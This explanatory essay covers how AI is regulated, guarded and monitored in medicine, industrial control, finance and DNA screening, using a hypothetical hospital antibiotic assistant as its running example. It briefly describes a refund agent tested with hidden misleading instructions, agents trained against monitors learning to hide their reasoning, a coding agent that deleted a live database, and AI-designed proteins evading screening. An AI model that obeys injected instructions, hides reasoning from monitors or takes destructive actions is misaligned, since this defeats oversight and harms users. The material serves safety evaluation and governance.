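In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including some software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment. The amount of evidence a regulator wants depends on what the manufacturer claims the device can do, according to *AI in imaging*, a 2024 article on regulation.

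*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) argues that regulators should assess the whole system of care around a product. From the early 2000s, for example, US public health insurance encouraged the use of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In a study the paper cites, radiologists did no better with this software, finding 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it.

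Another example comes from an FDA discussion paper. A program warns doctors that a patient is about to become unstable. The manufacturer retrains it, and the new version is equally accurate but gives the warning 15 minutes earlier. If doctors respond to the earlier alarm and find a patient who seems fine, they may start to ignore it, and no test of the software alone would reveal this.

Insurers' payment rules can also weaken doctors' oversight. A regulator might approve a program because doctors can always overrule it, but an insurer might then pay only for the treatments the program recommends.

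A full system view would require the FDA to approve a product for one hospital at a time, after looking at that hospital's staffing, training and insurers. The UK has a loose precedent in its fertility regulator, which licenses individual clinics to perform mitochondrial replacement and then approves each patient's treatment separately. Gerke and colleagues concede that hospital-by-hospital approval isn't feasible for AI, because the FDA lacks the staff and perhaps the legal power, and has long held that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. They suggest smaller steps, such as trials in the clinics where doctors will use the product, retraining for users, and reviews of how treatment patterns change over time. They also advise hospitals to think of an AI product as a new hire, since a doctor's exam results don't show how that doctor will fit into a team.

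Under a 2022 law, the FDA can now approve some changes to a device in advance by authorising a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the effects it could have on patients. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it for a new camera, and promise to release the update only if the program still detects a set share of diseased eyes. The manufacturer can then make that change without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety.

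A change plan addresses a concern raised by Gerke and colleagues, that manufacturers had good reason not to update their software. In 2020, every AI device the FDA had authorised was "locked", meaning it did not change with use, and an update could require another review. But the plan still mostly covers the product. The 15-minute warning could pass every accuracy test in its plan and still make the ward less safe, unless the plan also tests how doctors respond.

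The FDA has been slower to oversee how devices perform in practice. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance that recommended monitoring plans for some devices, and that September it asked the public how to measure AI devices in real use. Neither step required every manufacturer to measure accuracy at every hospital. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a missed diagnosis with AI looks much like one without it, so many errors are probably never reported to the FDA.

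Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one when a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* study of 950 authorised AI devices, 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can be as minor as a software fix, so these figures don't measure injuries. The early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that appeared fairly soon afterwards.

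The antibiotic assistant might be exempt from all of this, because US law excludes some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Whether the assistant qualifies would depend on its design and on how the FDA reads the exclusion. A doctor with forty drafts in the queue may be able to review each one in theory but have no time to do it, and a product regulator rarely sees such conditions on a ward.

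### Industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, for example by operating valves in a water plant or turbines in a power station. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on adding AI to these systems. The guidance creates no new approval requirement and leaves the decision to whoever runs the plant.

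The agencies first ask whether the plant needs AI or whether an established tool would do. If the operator goes ahead, they recommend keeping language models mostly on the business side, away from the machinery. Simpler predictive models can work closer to the equipment, for example to spot a bearing that is wearing out. The plant should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no direct route to the valves.

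In their guidance, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They are worried about invented facts and tighter coupling between actions.

The fallback plan is the part most worth copying. CISA wants operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to be able to bypass or replace the AI without stopping critical work. Contracts should let the operator, not just the vendor, switch off AI features. Operators should also list every component that relies on the AI, because switching off a forecasting tool does little good if a pump controller still depends on its forecasts.

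A fallback can decay without anyone noticing. Staff who rely on AI for years may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. CISA recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including gauges and their own senses. A hospital that plans to return to paper prescriptions during an outage could have the same problem if its staff have not practised with them since the last one.

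False alarms are another problem, and CISA advises operators to compare them with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators and 10 will fail next month. A detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators will raise about 59 alarms, of which only 9 are real. Engineers who find nothing wrong five times out of six will start to put off the inspections.

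CISA's example also involves a generator, and it lists only one risk, that the company replaces equipment too early. It omits the opposite error, in which the AI misses a failing generator and the maintenance team, trusting it, skips an inspection. Asking STPA's four questions about each action would have revealed this omission. The design is sensible but has no track record yet, since the example is fictional and the guidance has no figures on accidents or on how many operators follow its advice.

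### The 2010 flash crash

An operator can take its own AI offline. But a market can fail even when every firm controls its own software properly, because each firm's program reacts to prices that other firms' programs have moved.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. At 2:32 pm, a large fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. It used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

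High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with a 9% rule sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

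At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Its price steadied and began to recover, but the trouble had already spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had been moments before, some at a penny. The exchanges cancelled those trades.

The regulators' account has critics, including the exchange, which disputed the importance of the fund's sale. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, so the event involved deceptive orders as well as interactions between trading programs. The programs also followed fairly simple rules, and most were not AI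 in today's sense. Still, testing the fund's program against a calm market could not have revealed the loop between volume and selling.

The five-second pause worked without anyone knowing which program was at fault. US regulators later extended the idea to individual shares, with price limits that can trigger a pause in trading. These pauses depend on the price, which everyone can measure.

### Shared models and suppliers

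Supervisors of individual firms check whether each bank manages its own risks, while supervisors of the whole market have to consider what happens if many banks make the same sensible decision at once. Selling a falling asset may be prudent for one bank, but if fifty banks sell on the same model's advice, the price falls further and following the advice leaves them all poorer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* applies this distinction to AI, noting that controls at each firm help but a common weakness in widely used models could still affect the whole system. Models from different suppliers also tend to make some of the same mistakes, so variety among suppliers would reduce the danger without removing it.

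The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the whole UK financial system, returned to the subject in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended. In a project called Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are also simulating markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

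For now, few firms let AI trade on its own. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms, and 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that about 80% of those 105 had agents that support human decisions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. Only about half said they kept monitoring their systems after launch.

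Dependence on suppliers is more advanced. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and three providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, adds that 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. These figures are self-reported and come from a small sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The samples also differ between the two years.

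A bank can leave an AI supplier it finds unsafe, at some cost, but it cannot see how many other banks would be looking for a replacement on the same day. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, has therefore suggested that authorities track how critical each AI supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily firms could switch. In October 2025 it told the G20 that authorities were still at an "early stage" of monitoring AI, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). In October 2026 it recommended 12 practices for firms, though its decisions are not binding.

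The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which brings the services it sells to financial firms under the regulators' supervision. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that this power was "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Ministers expected to make the first designations that year.

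Designation would not provide an equivalent of the five-second pause. An exchange can stop trading briefly with little loss, but if a regulator paused a model that fifty banks used to detect fraud, those banks would have to stop payments or let them through unchecked. Market-wide supervision of shared models therefore depends on every bank having its own fallback, much as CISA recommends for power stations.

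### Screening DNA orders

In biology, the purchase of synthetic DNA is a checkpoint outside the AI model. Someone who used AI to help design a dangerous organism would still need physical genetic material, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares the requested sequence with those of known threats and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. It can then ask questions, refuse the order or contact the authorities.

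Like the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, this check works regardless of which model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. The supplier also has information that an AI developer lacks, such as the customer's delivery address and institution.

Few laws require this screening. The US government has published voluntary guidance since 2010. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. At the end of 2025, no federal statute required every US supplier to screen its orders, although separate laws on dangerous pathogens and exports still applied. The UK's 2024 guidance was also voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties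 in a draft Biotech Act in December 2025.

Many large suppliers screen anyway. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do so since 2009, and the group estimates that they hold about 80% of world capacity. Suppliers who screen bear the cost and lose some customers to those who don't, which is the usual argument for making screening compulsory. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short stretches of DNA on site, so a rule that covered only mail-order suppliers would miss some production.

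The screening of DNA orders has a mixed record. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders that good screening should have caught. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter known harmful proteins enough for screening software to miss many of them. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers to update the software, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the altered proteins judged most likely to still function. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unknown how dangerous the ones that got through would be. But improvements in AI design tools had made screening less effective, even though the suppliers' own software had not changed.

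### Rushby's guarded architecture

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, have tried to turn this kind of practice into a general design. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they prefer "safe use of AI", which means building a system that stays safe when the model is wrong, to "safe AI", which means making the model trustworthy.

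Engineers in other fields start from a system's known purpose. If they know that it plans deliveries or drafts antibiotic orders, they can list the ways it might hurt someone and decide how dependable each part has to be. They then treat the AI as an untrusted black box and put a guard outside it to check each output before it takes effect. Conventional software makes the best guard because engineers can know exactly how it works. They also use defence in depth, which means having enough separate protections that no single failure can cause an accident.

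Suppose 1% of the assistant's drafts contain a dangerous dose, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of these. Then one draft in 100,000 is dangerous and gets past the guard (0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001). Checking a short program that enforces a dose limit is much easier than running the enormous number of tests needed to prove that a language model is that reliable by itself.

The calculation holds only if the guard's miss rate stays the same when the model changes, and it may not. A new model could make fewer mistakes overall but more of the kind the guard misses, such as a dose below the fixed limit that is still too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The DNA suppliers had a similar problem.

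The guard also needs a safe fallback for when it rejects an action. A self-driving car can often slow down and stop, but pharmacy software that blocks an antibiotic order can leave a patient untreated, so it also has to call in a person.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need to use AI. A program cannot check whether a car's cameras have missed a pedestrian unless it can recognise pedestrians too. They want such a guard to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable" than the system it monitors. This standard is hard to meet because AI models often share errors, and it gets harder as the monitored model improves. They also admit that for much office work it is difficult even to say what a correct answer is.

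They go too far when they conclude that engineers should stop trying to align models. Their case for guards does not depend on that conclusion, and a guard works better when it has fewer dangerous outputs to catch. Elsewhere in the paper, they call improvements to the model "welcome and necessary".

### Applying this to general-purpose AI

All four fields benefit from a stated purpose. The FDA can ask whether an eye-screening program detects eye disease, but no comparable question exists for a model that both writes contracts and plans holidays. A hospital can still set a purpose by restricting such a model to antibiotic orders, but it then loses much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive, and staff who find the model useful will press for exceptions.

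Changes to an AI model are harder to control. A power station may keep the same turbine for decades, and a device manufacturer can describe next year's retraining in advance. A hospital that rents a model over the internet may have no say in when the developer replaces it, and the developer may not know what the new version can do until it has finished training it. A change plan can still set the tests any replacement must pass on the ward, but it cannot describe the modifications in advance, and the FDA relies on that description to judge their likely effects before they happen.

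The FDA has inspectors, and exchanges have rulebooks and the technical means to stop trades. But an AI office assistant that reads email and makes purchases may fall partly under privacy law, consumer law and the rules of the payment network, with nobody responsible for the combination. Even with a regulator, it would be hard to tell when to intervene. The pause in the flash crash worked because a falling price is easy to measure, whereas no single number would show that thousands of office assistants were giving bad advice.

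Safeguards on particular actions, such as a cap on payments or doses, transfer more easily because they don't depend on knowing everything the model might do. An organisation can also keep a manual alternative in case it has to switch the model off.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some harms come from what a system can do when it works perfectly, such as helping someone find flaws in software. A criminal misusing a system will not install a guard, so outsiders have to put the check on something the criminal still needs from someone else, as the DNA suppliers do.

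## What would have to be monitored?

A dose limit or a manual fallback can stop working because the software and staff around it keep changing. The hospital therefore has to keep collecting evidence about its safeguards, as well as the model, after the antibiotic assistant goes live. Many of the financial firms in the UK survey did not report doing this.

A scheme for the ward could start with a list of parts and build the other records on top of it.

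| What to record | Example | Where practice stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, suppliers, versions and permissions | The assistant can draft orders but not release them | Ordinary practice for software, though AI suppliers disclose little about their own parts |
| The path of each order | The draft relied on a body weight from March | In use within single organisations; proposed across several |
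| What happened to patients | A patient needed treatment for an overdose | Hospitals record serious harm, but often cannot tell whether AI contributed |
| Near misses | The dose limit blocked a tenfold overdose | Established in hospitals and aviation; companies share little about AI agents |
| The effect of each change on earlier evidence | A new model version cancels last month's accuracy test | Mostly proposed; the FDA's change plans are a partial version |
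| Patterns across organisations | Several pharmacies' agents make the same wrong substitution | Proposed for AI agents; exchanges and regulators already watch trades this way |

### The parts and who supplies them

The list should cover everything that can change an order, including the model version, the standing instructions, the sources the retrieval step reads, the tools and their permissions, the dose limit and the night rota. Each entry should give the supplier, the version and the name of whoever can change it. The list should also include shared equipment, such as the network that connected the drug cabinets in the hospital Wears and Cook described.

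Suppliers are easy to overlook when deciding what to monitor. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them for auditing whether an AI product still behaves acceptably when conditions change. They showed the list to 128 practitioners, whose comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside components and suppliers. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings of the first 43, which is good evidence that those requirements seem sensible to people who do this work. However, the practitioners did not rate the 44th, and the researchers have not yet tested the requirements in a real audit.

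The developer is unlikely to give the hospital a full list of parts, because it will treat much of the model's design and training data as trade secrets. The hospital can instead ask for advance notice of changes and a new version number whenever the developer alters the model or any hidden instructions. The hospital would then know that something had changed without the developer having to reveal how the product works.

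### Tracing one order

Suppose a patient again gets twice the right dose. The model may have miscalculated, the retrieval step may have fetched an old weight, or the doctor may have approved the draft without reading it. To find out which happened, the hospital needs one identifying number that stays with the order through every piece of software. It would use that number to label its records of the model version, the pages the model received, the draft and any warning, each tool call, the doctor's changes, how long the draft was open, and what the pharmacy dispensed.

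Decisions are harder to trace when several agents work on the same order. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision can develop over several exchanges between agents, so that no single log contains the whole chain. They recommend keeping a readable record of each handover, with the sender, the recipient, the task and the relevant context. To test the records, they suggest giving reviewers a finished case and measuring how accurately and quickly the reviewers can reconstruct it.

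Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the hospital might want to keep that reasoning too. It often helps reviewers, but it does not always match how the model produced the answer. Reid and colleagues also warn developers not to train agents on the scores that monitors give their reasoning or messages, because this could reward agents for hiding what the monitors look for.

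All this produces a lot of data. If the assistant drafts 100 orders a day and each creates 20 log entries, the hospital collects 730,000 entries a year. To save money, it could keep full details only for a random sample and for orders that someone blocked, changed or complained about. But a fault that nobody notices for six months may then be missing from the detailed records.

The log also contains diagnoses, so a thief may learn as much from it as from the patient records. The hospital can reduce this risk by storing a reference to the page the model read instead of a copy, if the record system keeps old versions of its pages. Doctors may also object to the log, because it records how long each draft stayed open and therefore shows how fast each doctor works.

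### Harm and near misses

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, separates a failure from the harm it may cause. For one kind of failure:

expected harm per use = P(F) × P(H | F) × S

P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F) is the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and hurts someone, and S is the average severity of the harm. The formula simply keeps these three terms separate, which makes clear that each needs its own evidence. Srivastava does not present it as a forecast.

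Suppose 1% of the assistant's drafts contain a dangerous dose, the safeguards miss one in 100 of these, and half of the patients who receive such a dose are harmed. Then one draft in 20,000 harms a patient, or about one patient every 200 days at 100 drafts a day. Over the same period, the doctors and the dose limit stop about 198 dangerous drafts. These near misses are far more useful for monitoring than the single injury, because they occur almost daily and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

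A fall in near misses can be bad news, however, if doctors have stopped noticing them. Srivastava recommends planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch, as do Reid and colleagues. The hospital would have to make sure the pharmacy could never dispense a planted order. Whether doctors have the time and authority to respond is a separate question.

Srivastava also proposes that after a near miss, hospital staff reproduce the fault, contain it, repair it and verify the repair, then change at least one test so that the same fault cannot return unnoticed. If the consequences could be severe, people who did not make the repair must verify it.

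Some harm involves no failure. The assistant might follow the hospital's antibiotic guideline perfectly, and the guideline might encourage so much use of one drug that bacteria become resistant to it. No error log would reveal this, so the hospital would have to track which drugs it uses and how well they still work.

Hospitals could learn from one another's near misses, but companies rarely publish theirs for fear of harming their reputations. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that had already become public, such as a coding agent deleting a company's live database. As a result, each hospital may have to discover the same fault for itself.

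### Thirty thousand orders without a failure

In the example above, a dangerous dose reaches a patient once in 10,000 drafts. Suppose the hospital wants to show that its real rate is lower than this. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n drafts in a row without such a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. The hospital needs n to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

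n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

After about 30,000 drafts without a failure, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the usual shortcut, the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of failure-free trials to estimate the highest plausible failure rate. At 100 drafts a day, reaching 30,000 takes 300 days. If one draft fails, the hospital needs about 47,400 drafts in total, or 474 days.

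Even then, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the assistant's 36,500 drafts a year would lead to three or four dangerous doses, and the chance of a year without one would be less than 3%.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff notice only half of them, 30,000 drafts with no noticed failures support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 1 in 5,000.

Another assumption is that the drafts are independent and typical of future work. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment and operators, and that a clean record does not establish how a robot will perform when conditions change. Similarly, a few hundred of the ward's drafts may come from one outbreak of an infection, and a record from adult wards is weak evidence of how the assistant will perform for children. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent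 Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), more clean runs may not help an assessor who has no other evidence to rule out bad reasons for the clean record. For instance, the assistant may have had only easy cases.

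The record also reflects the combined work of the assistant and the doctors. If the doctors stopped 300 dangerous drafts during those 300 days, the hospital has evidence for keeping their review, but none for letting the assistant release orders without it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the same point about any agent that works under review, since its clean runs may be evidence about the reviewer.

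Finally, the calculation assumes that the system stays the same for all 30,000 drafts. If the developer replaces the model every 90 days and the hospital restarts its count each time, the count never exceeds 9,000 drafts, which support a limit of about 1 in 3,000. Ten hospitals with the same configuration could pool their records and reach 30,000 in a month. But they would have to share data about patients and failures, and their rotas and patients would still differ.

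The hospital needs a rule for which changes restart the count. Installing a new model should restart it, but changing the font on the doctor's screen need not, since that hardly affects how the model calculates a dose. The rule must also cover the changes that fall between these two.

### Evidence that expires

Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED), dated November 2026, provides such a rule. Each piece of evidence is recorded with the exact configuration that produced it, a review date and, where appropriate, an expiry date. The evaluator also declares which parts the evidence depends on, and how heavily. When a part changes, Srivastava's default table determines what happens to the evidence.

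| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the part | Part is relevant to the evidence | Part is peripheral to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the hospital can rely on the evidence for existing permissions until a deadline, but not for new ones. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to "unresolved", which Srivastava insists is not the same as safe.

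Suppose the developer makes a major change by replacing the assistant's model. A test of how accurately the assistant calculates doses depends critically on the model, so its results are no longer valid. A study of how well doctors spot bad drafts depends on the model less directly, but the hospital has to repeat it because the new model may make different mistakes. A test showing that the pharmacy software rejects doses above the fixed limit remains valid because it doesn't depend on the model.

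The record of 30,000 clean drafts depends on nearly every part of the system, so a major change to almost any part invalidates it. Results from narrower tests stay valid longer, and the tests are often quicker to run. By the same formula, if the dose limit blocked all 2,995 overdoses in a deliberate test, that would show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A computer could run that test overnight. The hospital could combine this figure with the model's own error rate, as Bloomfield and Rushby's guarded design allows, although neither figure covers dangerous doses below the limit.

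Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented customer service agent that issues refunds. In 20 trials with misleading instructions hidden in a document, the agent attempts an excessive refund three times. The evaluators then force 25 attempts at excessive refunds to see whether the payment software stops them, and it blocks them all. But with so few trials, the software's failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the evaluators can't yet conclude that it is below the 10% maximum they had set beforehand. After an independent check is added to the software, it blocks all of 60 forced attempts, which means the failure rate could be as high as 6%. The agent then gets a 30-day trial on 5% of customer requests.

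The main weakness is that the list of dependencies may be incomplete. If a record declares no dependencies, R-BED requires a retest after anything larger than a patch. But if an evaluator lists four dependencies and forgets a fifth, a change to the fifth does not trigger a retest. The operators of the frozen drug cabinets would probably have made that mistake. Someone also has to decide whether a change is minor or major, and for a hosted model the hospital may have to rely on what the developer tells it. Srivastava acknowledges that a long series of patches could add up to a different product without triggering a retest.

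Nobody has yet shown that R-BED leads to better decisions or that an ordinary organisation could maintain the records it requires. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost.

### What an auditor can see

An outside auditor could check the hospital's records but would not see everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual levels of access. A company's own staff can inspect the model and its training, a trusted auditor can inspect part of this, and independent researchers and users can only try inputs and look at the outputs. Users still notice things that developers miss, because they use the product in situations that did not arise in laboratory testing.

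Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat monitoring as a statistical problem. The auditor states a limit, such as the share of kidney patients for whom the product may draft a dose above the recommended one, and keeps estimating the risk that the product exceeds that limit. They argue for such audits but, despite the paper's title, report no results from the field.

The limits a system must stay within have to be set before anyone can monitor whether it does. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than others. The developer replied that it was fair by a different measure, because a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data, and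 further monitoring could not have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about what the software was supposed to achieve.

"Safe" is similarly vague for the hospital. The pharmacy may see a low overdose rate as success while emergency doctors complain that patients wait too long for treatment. The hospital should set limits for both overdoses and waiting times before it looks at the results.

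### When agents work across organisations

Suppose the hospital's assistant sends a discharge prescription to a pharmacy chain, whose own agent replaces an out-of-stock antibiotic with a similar one. The patient is allergic to the replacement, but the allergy note stayed in the hospital's system. Neither organisation can find the fault from its own records, because the hospital's log shows a correct prescription and the pharmacy's log shows a permitted substitution.

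Reid and colleagues divide such arrangements into three tiers, according to the rules the agents' owners share. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent and can monitor them all. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, as the hospital and the pharmacies might. In "open environments", agents deal with unknown parties on the internet, and nobody can require those parties to keep a log. A hospital has little reason to let its ordering agent operate there.

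For the federated tier, they propose that each agent carry an identity that others can verify, and that each organisation add its own record of events to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each organisation would sign its entries cryptographically so that it could not later deny having made them, though a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true. The members would also test their agents together and pool some data to look for patterns across organisations, such as the same bad substitution at five pharmacies.

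A shared log raises the privacy and trade-secret problems again, and the hospital cannot get patient data back once another company has it. Agents can partly address this by working with placeholders instead of names and birth dates, while separate software fills in only the details that the recipient is allowed to have. Sharing patterns without the underlying records also has some precedent. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection together without sharing customer data.

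Most of this is not yet common practice. Reid and colleagues, who spoke with companies in mid-2026, report that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately and that customer-facing agents tend to have narrow tasks and strict limits. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, describes current risk frameworks as unequipped for agents that belong to different organisations.

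The consensus from Singapore's AI safety meeting in May 2026 also covers these risks. One of its ten principles for managing agents is "multi-agent stability", meaning resilience to failures caused by interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and errors that spread from one agent to the next. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate work, and deployers should test the agents together even if each has passed alone. Parts of this are in use. For example, Anthropic limits how far agents in one of its products can delegate and how many can run at once. Such limits contain damage within one company's product, but testing different companies' agents together is harder, partly because each company wants to protect its own technology.

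In *Coordination transparency* (*AI & Society*), Bohr argues that approval screens and explanations of single outputs can give people an illusion of control while the important decisions emerge from interactions between machines. Bohr proposes overseeing those interactions directly, with logs, live monitoring of how the agents coordinate, points at which someone can intervene, and limits on what the agents may do together. The flash crash supports the basic idea, because no firm could see the whole pattern of trading from its own records. Live monitoring depends on people knowing what to look for, though, and they could easily miss a slow drift towards worse prescriptions.

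### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The hospital would now have test results, logs, near misses and patient outcomes, but this evidence alone does not establish that the assistant is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and military aircraft. The ward's safety case might begin with the claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for drafting antibiotic orders, and support it with narrower claims.

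| Supporting claim | Evidence | Changes that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy software blocks doses above the fixed limit | 2,995 forced overdoses, none accepted | An update to the pharmacy software |
| The assistant uses a recent body weight | The weight and date recorded with each draft | A new record system or retrieval tool |
| Doctors catch dangerous doses below the limit | Planted errors and near misses | A new model, screen or rota |
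| Patients who need an antibiotic get one in time | Time to first dose, compared with similar wards | A new approval rule or fallback |

The argument has to explain why these claims together are enough. For instance, the dose limit guards against large overdoses and the doctors catch smaller ones, so a night shift with too few doctors weakens the argument even if the software works perfectly.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the research behind this work, which it calls "alignment safety cases". In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, list the hazards, record how they removed or reduced each one, and keep the document current until the product is retired. Alignment safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished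 model, and their evidence that it is safe is that tests found no dangerous behaviour. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise notes that engineers usually list the hazards first and then organise the argument around them. One influential proposal for AI safety cases considers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A hospital could therefore have a sound safety case of this kind that does not cover a double dose of antibiotics.

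Feakins and colleagues are right that passing tests at release is weak evidence, especially when a clean record supports so little. Their objection to splitting the argument into parts, such as a separate safety case for a model's initial training, is less convincing. As *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out, engineers commonly combine safety cases for components into one for the whole application. A developer cannot list the hazards of every hospital ward that uses its model, but its safety case could still be useful as one part of a hospital's, because the hospital cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. The developer's case would need to state which version it covers and what it assumes about the people and software around the model.

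Feakins and colleagues also use the term "paper safety" for a safety case used only to approve a decision someone has already made. The hospital could make this mistake as easily as a developer, by filing its safety case at launch and never reopening it. The last column of the table is meant to prevent this, but it works only if whoever maintains the case is told when the model, rota or software version changes.

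## Who must be able to act on a warning?

The ward's safety case relies on doctors to catch dangerous doses below the pharmacy's fixed limit. Engineers call someone in this position a "human in the loop", because the system's work takes effect only when that person approves it. Suppose a doctor rejects three drafts in one evening because the assistant used an old body weight each time. This protects those three patients, but the next patient still depends on whoever opens the next draft noticing the error. To stop the error from recurring, someone must repair the retrieval step or switch off the ordering tool, and the doctor cannot do either with an approval button.

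### What a reviewer needs

Even catching one bad draft takes more than a button. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, set out four conditions for overseeing an AI agent effectively:

- **Knowledge:** the reviewer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the reviewer can see how the agent reached its answer, as well as the answer itself.
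- **Control:** the reviewer can set limits, for example on which files the agent may open.
- **Intervention:** the reviewer can stop, correct or undo the agent's work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. But developers of the products that Passi and Singh observed had put most of their effort into intervention. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving users a clear account of what an agent has done.

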